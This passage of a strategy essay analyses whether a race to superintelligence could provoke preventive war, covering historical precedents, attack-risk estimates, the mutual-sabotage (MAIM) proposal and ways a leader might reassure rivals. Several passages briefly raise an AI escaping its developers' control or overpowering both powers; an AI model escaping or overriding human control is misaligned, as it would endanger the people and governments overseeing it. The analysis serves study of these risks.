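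According to Patell and Guest, an adversary might doubt three things: that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A Chinese leader who thought each was 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at about 51%.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that uncertainty can also cause wars that would not happen if states had full information. A state would not start building a dangerous weapon if its rival could see the project and would certainly attack it. A hidden project is more tempting, so the rival has to act on suspicion and will sometimes attack a project that doesn't exist. The paper's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no stockpiles of the weapons that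 the US government said it feared.

AI projects are partly hidden. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but not a better training method or an unreleased model. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A false belief that a rival was close to being able to launch a disarming first strike could start a war as easily as a true one. Sarah Kreps puts the greatest danger in a long, ambiguous period before general AI arrives, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. The model only partly supports this. More openness would prevent mistaken attacks, but B would also learn if its worst fear was correct, and greater speed would make the shift more abrupt.

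### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Germany's decision to risk war in 1914 is the usual example of preventive thinking. Russia was carrying out an army programme that would have enlarged its peacetime forces by about 40% by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring those forces to the German border faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him a few months before the war that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still hope to win it.

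Historians disagree about how far this fear drove the decision, since Berlin also wanted to support Austria and hoped Russia would stay out. Fearon quotes a cable of 18 July in which Jagow predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia was in fact willing to fight, so the German leaders misjudged its intentions as well as fearing its growth, and both made them more willing to risk war. The case also makes the model less reassuring. Germany took the risk even though there was room for later bargaining, since a war in 1917 would have been very costly for Russia too.

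Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a closer parallel to the present dispute over chips, because an embargo helped create the pressure to attack. The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil, leaving Japan with stocks that would last two years at most. Japan's navy was about 70% as large as the American one, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30% by 1944 as new American ships entered service. Japan could either give up most of its conquests in China or fight before its fuel ran out.

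Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, use Japan and Nazi Germany to criticise the Fearon and Powell models. They argue that both countries were weak but rising, and that under these models a rising state should want to keep the peace while it grows. Japan's industry had grown quickly for decades, but by late 1941 its leaders expected their military position to get much worse very soon. China could be in a similar position, gaining on the United States in manufacturing and ships while fearing that a shortage of chips will leave it behind in the technology that matters most.

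The model fits Japan badly in another respect. A state with only a 10% chance of winning a final war, and losses of 3 from fighting it, would expect to end up worse off by fighting. Japan's prospects in a war to the finish were probably no better than that, but its leaders hoped that a quick series of victories would persuade the Americans to settle. They were disastrously wrong, and their mistake shows that a desperate government can convince itself a war will stay limited when the enemy intends to fight to the finish.

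The comparison between Japan's oil and China's AI chips has limits. Japan's fleet would have stopped moving without oil, but China's armed forces can fight without the newest AI chips, and Chinese companies can make or rent some of the ones they lack.

### The American nuclear monopoly and China's bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic weapons, and it expected to lose that advantage. Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

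The likely toll of a war largely explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The American stockpile held about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. The shift in power also did not look urgent, because American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

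The debate over preventive war continued after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war because a first strike would probably not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. That September, the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

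In 1963, when the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and China had none, Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). That July, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied bombing, sabotage, and raids by Nationalist Chinese forces from Taiwan.

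Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that a raid would probably only delay the programme while the United States took the political blame. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. The bomb used uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so they had been wrong about which plants mattered.

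Both episodes ended peacefully, although the declining state was far stronger than its rival and had the means to attack. In 1949 war would have been too damaging, and in 1964 the expected shift in power was too small. Both outcomes fit the model, but neither tests the case that worries people about AI, in which the shift would be large and a later war would do the winner little damage.

### Whether democracies avoid preventive war

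President Truman told Americans in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) proposed a similar theory, that only non-democratic states wage preventive wars against rising challengers. In his theory, a declining democracy tries to accommodate the challenger if it is also a democracy, and builds a defensive alliance against it if it isn't. Voters dislike paying for a war against a danger that may never arrive, and an unprovoked attack is hard to justify to them.

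Critics have found exceptions. Jack Levy and Joseph Gochal argued in *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001) that Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 mainly because a large arms deal with the Soviet bloc was about to make Egypt much stronger. Israel also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003. Marc Trachtenberg's *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007) found preventive thinking in several American administrations, including some that did not act on it.

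A defender of the theory can limit it to contests between great powers, which excludes Israel and Iraq. The theory then fits the record better, but very few cases remain. American restraint in 1949 and 1964 is among the best evidence for it, though the officials involved gave practical as well as moral reasons. Democracy probably makes an unprovoked great-power war somewhat less likely. It seems much less of an obstacle to a short air raid or a covert operation, which a leader can order before the public can object.

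Even if the theory holds, it offers little reassurance about AI. If the United States leads, the state with a motive for preventive attack is China, which is not a democracy. If China leads, American restraint is not certain either. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might act to keep China from building general AI. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the report as suggesting military strikes and notes that critics called the idea reckless. Recommending an exercise is far from recommending an attack, but a Chinese official who read both documents could conclude that Washington is as willing as any other government to consider one.

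### How likely an attack over AI is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for war over general AI and concluded that such a war is unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on the technology than to stop another state from getting one.

According to the AI newsletter Import AI, RAND bases its judgement on four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive strategy would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. RAND thinks an attack is most likely if leaders expect general AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

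The model helps explain why preserving a monopoly might be the stronger motive. The state with the monopoly takes B's place, since it now expects to lose ground. Suppose its rival would have only a 0.1 probability of winning a war today, and the monopolist's AI would let it fight that war at no cost to itself. If a later war would cost the rival 3, the monopolist prefers to attack once it expects the rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 0.31. A follower for which war today would cost 3 must expect a larger shift before it prefers to attack, even in the most dangerous row of the table. The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious counterexample, but the United States had only a few dozen bombs and faced the Red Army in central Europe, so it never had the option of a low-cost war.

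Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine two assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence. The first is that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, a rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons rather than start an all-out war, and hope that the United States would prefer a limited exchange to mutual destruction.

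They see three reasons a rival might not attack, and think none of them helps a country that wants to race. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The project might stay secret, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody could spare time for safety. They also cite a series of war games in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

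A rival that can steal the leader's models has less need to attack, so security that prevents theft may make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman point out that concentrating the work in a few well-guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman describe what rational governments would do if superintelligence were sure to bring a decisive advantage, but they do not estimate how likely that is. Burdette and Demelash ask how likely war is, taking into account how likely its preconditions are. To use invented numbers, if there were a one-in-ten chance that leaders became convinced a decisive shift was near, and a one-in-three chance that they then attacked, the overall risk would be about 3%, which is low in absolute terms but still alarming.

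Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. Many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over a data centre, which looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk if the rival's best AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

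A limited strike is the most plausible form of preventive attack, and the case for one depends heavily on the risk of escalation. In the earlier example, a complete shift is certain and would leave B with nothing. A strike with an even chance of cancelling the shift for good, which would let B keep its half share, is worth 2.25 to B on average. If B would lose 50 in a nuclear war, five times everything in dispute, the strike makes sense only if B thinks the risk of one is below 4.5%. If a successful strike would delay the shift by just one period, the limit falls below half a percent. Governments cannot estimate such a risk anywhere near that precisely.

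An attack would more realistically delay a rival's AI progress than stop it. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Leaders would also know too little about the other side's progress to justify a war, and they would have no obvious threshold for starting one. The lack of a threshold may be the most serious problem for an attacker, since it may hit a company that only makes chatbots if it strikes too early, and the rival may already be able to retaliate if it waits too long.

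Individual data centres are easy enough to hit. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. The attack shows that a state will treat commercial servers as targets. But it is little evidence of whether China would bomb data centres in Tennessee, because Iran was retaliating during a war that had already begun and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

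A Chinese government might, however, see even a commercial American laboratory as an arm of the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders still think this way, an American company could alarm them even without a government project behind it.

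Burdette and Demelash's low estimate looks right for now. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, nobody has shown that AI can remove a nuclear deterrent, and most leaders do not seem to believe that a decisive shift is close. Of these three conditions, only the second depends mainly on physics and engineering. The American lead could grow or Beijing's beliefs could change within a year or two, and Washington is deliberately trying to widen its lead.

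Warning governments about superintelligence may therefore make an attack more likely. Import AI notes that leaders who come to believe in very powerful AI are also the ones most likely to consider attacking a rival's project. Keeping them ignorant would be worse, since Rendall and colleagues expect the same complacency to leave governments unprepared for an AI that escapes control. But a warning that describes superintelligence only as a prize for whoever gets there first gives the state that is behind a reason to strike. If leaders also hear that the winner might lose control of it, they have a reason to stop their own project too.

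## Threats of sabotage as a way to preserve the balance

A government that fears a rival's AI project might sabotage it instead of starting a war, and might threaten to do so in advance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy based on such threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, each power could disable the others' most dangerous AI projects, so none would dare to seek sole control of superintelligence.

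### How the threat would work

A rival that built a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger every country. Either prospect could lead a state to sabotage the project. The proposal's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to detect and disrupt it.

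A state could respond to a rival's attempt at recursive AI self-improvement with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, because the rival expects that the other state would stop its attempt before it succeeded and so never starts.

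Threats of sabotage work only if AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. The paper therefore proposes that governments tell one another which projects they would treat as dangerous, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. They hope the standoff would delay a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they can verify.

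The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, and making more AI chips at home. These aims partly conflict with deterrence, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. A laboratory would have to keep its models safe from terrorists while staying open to sabotage by Chinese intelligence. Making chips at home would reduce America's dependence on Taiwan, but Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragility of the chip supply chain among the things that make AI projects vulnerable.

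Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because each could seriously damage the others' projects, and they recommend that governments make the standoff more stable. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the proposal, says more cautiously that states may soon enter such a standoff.

States have the means to sabotage rival AI projects, but there is little sign that fear of sabotage has slowed any laboratory. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to see sabotage as a deterrent so far. Most reports of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

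### Compared with nuclear deterrence

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, or a project that it might lose control of |
| Whether others can see the trigger | Yes, usually in time to respond | Partly, because data centres are visible but research methods and unreleased models are not |
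| Whether the response succeeds | Almost certainly, because enough weapons survive the first strike | Uncertain, and it may only cause a delay |
| What follows the response | Both countries lie in ruins | The project's owner may give up, rebuild or retaliate |
| Whether acting first helps | No, because the victim can still retaliate | Yes, because sabotage has to come before the project succeeds |

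The most dangerous difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence may be that MAIM rewards acting first and depends on a first strike, which nuclear deterrence discourages. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned in March 2025 that each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to block the attack. That possibility would give the racing side a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

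The red line is also hard to draw. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear launch. Laboratories have already begun automating their research, and they can automate a little more each month without any single month looking like the moment to attack.

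David Abecassis makes a related point in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence. A developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because any model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from a distance, though even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it.

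A state that threatens sabotage could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and order an attack. They could also miss a real danger that came from a better algorithm rather than more chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built at much lower cost than those of its American rivals.

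Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a government watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. It has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one. On average it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever dangerous projects are rare. Nuclear early warning has produced false alarms too, but a government that doubts a warning can wait for the first explosion and still retaliate.

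Inspections would help, and the paper argues that threatening sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular. A state needs to be able to tell whether a red line has been crossed before it can credibly threaten to respond, but under the proposal it can tell clearly only after its threat has secured inspections. To avoid this, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets outside AI. The other government would probably regard that as blackmail.

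### Three claims behind the prediction

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it, and estimates how likely each is:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will sabotage American AI to prevent this, delaying it by at least six months (about 60%).
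3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

If all three claims are true, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Multiplying the estimates gives this descriptive conclusion a probability of about 25%. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage. Delaney treats the United States as the leader for simplicity, but the argument would work the same way with the roles reversed.

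The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not all of these cases would lead to war, but any assessment of the scheme should weigh them against the 25% chance that it works. Both numbers are rough because the claims affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate hard.

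**China's fear of losing its power.** Delaney uses "losing almost all its power" to mean that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. The fear is most plausible if automated research turns a small American lead into a very large one. China would be no safer if the United States lost control of its superintelligence, since the AI could then overpower both countries. However, even a superintelligence might leave China with dozens of usable nuclear warheads. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a lead in AI can undermine that deterrent, but the technical obstacles to a disarming strike are still formidable.

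China might also fail to recognize the danger in time. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Good spies could tell Beijing what American laboratories are doing, but not what the results would mean for the balance of power. AI would also have to improve at the right speed. If progress is too slow, the United States never gets far enough ahead to threaten China's survival, and if it is too fast, China may have no time to react. An estimate of 70% looks high while Chinese officials mostly expect a gradual competition.

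If China did expect to lose its power, the commitment problem would give it good reason to attack, but escalation would be a serious risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative, and most governments now regard training AI as a normal business activity.

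Small covert attacks are much easier to imagine, but Karl Mueller observes in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that attacks small or subtle enough to hide are likely to have more limited effects. This is a problem for the whole proposal, because the attacks China would be most willing to make are the ones least likely to delay American AI by six months.

China could also copy American AI instead of sabotaging it. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach general AI first, steal what it needs, and then put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a superintelligence built by a private company. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, replied that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap. But counting theft as sabotage makes MAIM's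 prediction much easier to satisfy. Theft removes the leader's advantage, but it doesn't stop anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence.

The United States might back down if China threatened to sabotage its AI projects. American voters would probably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and a president could present a halt as a decision about safety. China could make backing down easier by limiting its own AI too. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would be much more likely to escalate.

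However, American leaders might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. They might also refuse to look weak. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would protect its AI projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear red lines.

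Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that governments should want the standoff. Delaney suggests comparing three outcomes: a nuclear war triggered by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. Someone who thinks researchers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war, or about sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party, might not.

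The choice between a standoff and an American lead already affects decisions about how tightly to secure laboratories. Supporters of an American lead want the best security available. Supporters of the standoff have a reason to leave laboratories somewhat exposed to foreign spies, because a rival that can observe a project and quietly disrupt it has less need to attack it with missiles.

### Whether a big enough prize breaks the threat

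Threats can deter a state by making an action unlikely to succeed (denial) or by imposing a penalty even if it succeeds (punishment). Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state gives up roughly as much by halting its own project as it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so the state may race anyway and hope that the sabotage fails.

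A small calculation shows how demanding this makes the threat. Suppose that holding back is worth 0 to a state, that racing successfully is worth *V*, and that racing and suffering successful sabotage costs it *L*. If sabotage succeeds with probability *k*, racing is worth (1 − *k*)*V* − *kL*. The state holds back only if:

*k* > *V*/(*V* + *L*)

If the prize and the loss, *L*, are equally large, sabotage needs a better than even chance of success to deter the state. If the prize is ten times as large as the loss, sabotage needs a 91% chance, and if it is a hundred times as large, 99%. When the state would lose little more than the money it spent on the project, *L* is small and only near-certain sabotage deters it.

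Present methods of sabotage do not look very reliable. A developer whose training run fails can return to an earlier saved version and continue. According to MIRI's analysis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. A rival could increase *L* by threatening targets outside AI, but that would be deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

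Some critics go further and compare superintelligence to a jackpot. If its value is unlimited, *V*/(*V* + *L*) approaches 1, and no realistic chance of sabotage would deter a state from racing. But an unlimited prize would also justify a nuclear war that offered any chance of winning it, and governments do not behave as though they valued anything that highly. Leaders who want to survive and keep their countries intact also care about the losses.

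The jackpot argument also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control. Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to its owner if it stays under control and −1,000 if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of losing control, winning the race has an expected value of 90 − 100, or −10, and the state should hold back even if nobody threatens it. A government is therefore most tempted to race when it is confident it can control what it builds.

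Sabotage that only causes delay could still preserve the balance of power. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. Suppose country A leads country B by six months, and sabotage then delays A by six months and B by two. A's lead shrinks to two months. The American lead in models is measured in months, so delays of this size would matter a great deal. They would also allow more time for research on controlling a dangerous superintelligence, though they would not prevent either country from eventually building one.

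### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these objections in September 2025. They argue that MAIM is meant to disable a project before it succeeds, so critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM doesn't require a state to survive a first strike and hit back. Nor does the victim need to know who attacked, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the saboteur stays hidden.

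This answers part of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which they treated retaliation as essential. But the point about hidden saboteurs is only partly right, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government can't take an attack as a warning from Beijing if it doesn't know that Beijing was responsible, or if it mistakes the damage for an accident.

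Supporters of deterrence by sabotage reply that deterrence often works without precise red lines. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The example shows that precision is not always necessary, but a foreign government has no everyday reason to come close to disabling the grid. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate more of their research every month, which makes a vague limit on automation harder to respect.

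Their answer on speed is that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. If it took days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, the main red line would come too late. They suggest that better inspections could support earlier red lines. Abecassis would also draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. That would mean giving up or delaying some benefits of advanced AI.

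One objection is that a determined state would race anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage threats would still slow it down, because protecting a project takes money and effort that could have gone into research. A state that refused all inspections and kept building would also reveal its hostile intentions, and other states could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". The response partly answers the objection, since a slower race gives everyone more time. But the next steps would presumably include larger attacks, which might start the kind of preventive war the policy was meant to prevent.

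Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them, so a shared understanding might be safer than leaving each side to guess. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody would consider sabotage. But it doesn't show that openly threatening sabotage is safer than promising not to attack, or than making AI projects harder to damage, which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence, but that would also make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

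Proponents of threatening sabotage answer the problem of false alarms least well. They agree that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their main remedy is inspections, which they argue states would have a reason to accept under the pressure of deterrence. They might, but states would have to get through the most dangerous period before the inspections worked.

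### Whether the scheme favours democracies

Mutual sabotage helps whichever state is behind, because it stops the leader from turning its advantage into dominance. For now that mostly means China, so the United States would give up more than it gained. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the arrangement would lock in today's balance of power and end any hope of using AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. If China took the lead, the same arrangement would protect the democracies.

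Secrecy gives authoritarian states a further advantage. AI Frontiers argues that American laboratories are easier to spy on, partly because private companies have paid too little attention to security. China's government faces fewer limits on monitoring its own people to find foreign agents, and Chinese companies have to help it when asked. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some view of their progress, but not of the work they keep secret.

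Secrecy makes a Chinese laboratory harder to sabotage, but if American agencies can't see inside it, they are more likely to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. The United States is more open, which makes its projects easier to sabotage but also lets Beijing see when one is less alarming than it looks.

Private ownership has mixed effects. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is hard to cripple because it is large and diverse, but that its companies may resist spending money on protection. Washington might struggle to stop several competing companies from crossing a red line. It might also choose not to try, since MIRI's analysis suggests that a government could let its companies race ahead for fear that interfering would ruin the country's chance of winning. China's more centralised government could probably order a halt faster, but other countries would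 find it harder to confirm that the halt was real.

Public opinion may make a democracy more likely to back down. Delaney expects the American government to remain accountable enough to prefer a settlement to a nuclear war. That accountability would make sabotage more effective against the United States, though public anger after an attack on American soil could make the government less willing to settle.

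The two sides would also have different amounts to lose. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, so it would lose roughly seven times as much if each side destroyed a tenth of the other's. Mueller compares an exchange of sabotage to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. Russia would lose even less than China. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little chance of competing in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

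## How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A state that expects to be safe in second place has little reason to sabotage the leader's AI projects or start a war over them. The leader could therefore protect itself through reassurance, meaning steps that make its promise not to use its advantage against a rival's survival believable. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make such a promise credible even if AI gave it overwhelming power. They call this policy restraint. The United States would go on developing AI and might keep its lead, but it would convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, the paper's word for threatening a country's very survival. (CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" for something else, a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy.)

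Patell and Guest argue that restraint towards China would serve the United States' own interests. A preventive war with a rival of similar strength would badly damage the United States even if it won, so giving up the option of dominating that rival is worthwhile if it makes the war less likely. For much the same reason, the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

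The promise would have to cover the Communist Party's rule as well as China's borders, because Beijing also has reason to fear plans like Amodei's to weaken autocracies from within.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

A government that intends to break a promise can make it just as easily as one that intends to keep it. Rivals therefore give more weight to costly signals, which are actions that either reveal a government's intentions or give it a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. The theory came from the study of threats, but each kind of signal has an equivalent for promising restraint.

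| Signal | When the state pays | Use in a threat | Use for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public vow to defend an ally | A public vow to respect rivals' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Paying for research on making AI follow its rules |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's territory | Continuing to pay for that research |
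| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which save lives if it fights | Leaving valuable assets with a third party |

Sunk costs can make a threat believable because a bluffing government would rather not pay them, but they are a poor way to signal restraint. Suppose a war with state B would cost state A 30. A restrained government in A would gain nothing by exploiting B, while an aggressive one would gain 50. The restrained government would pay up to 30 to persuade B not to attack. The aggressive one would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. The aggressive government will pay any price the restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

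Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what A wants to do later. If A would lose 60 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would keep it. B can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

### Larger prizes and new governments

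A penalty large enough to deter betrayal today may be too small later. Suppose a leading state, A, would lose 5 in trade and reputation by betraying its rival, B. If betrayal would gain A 3 today, A would end up 2 worse off, so it keeps its promise. If AI later raises the gain to 50, A would end up 45 better off by betraying B. B can work this out in advance, so A's promise doesn't reassure B even while A still has reason to keep it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

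A could choose a deposit whose value grows with the economy. If the economy grew tenfold, a penalty of 5 would become 50, which would just match the gain. However, the value of dominating everyone else might grow faster. Patell and Guest also suggest pledging things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover them.

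The type shift problem is that A's aims may change. A new president may want things the last one didn't, and a sitting president may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. Nobody now in government has held that much power, so a rival may assume the worst about how A's leaders would use it.

In the model, B refrains from attacking if the chance that A turns aggressive is no higher than B's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being trampled. If those losses are 30 and 100, B can tolerate a risk of 30%. If each four-year presidential term brings a 10% chance of a government that would trample B, the risk reaches 27% after three terms and 34% after four, so B could tolerate 12 years of weakness but not 16. The length of a lead therefore matters, because a rival that expects to catch up within a decade needs the promise to hold only for that decade.

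### Taking the option away

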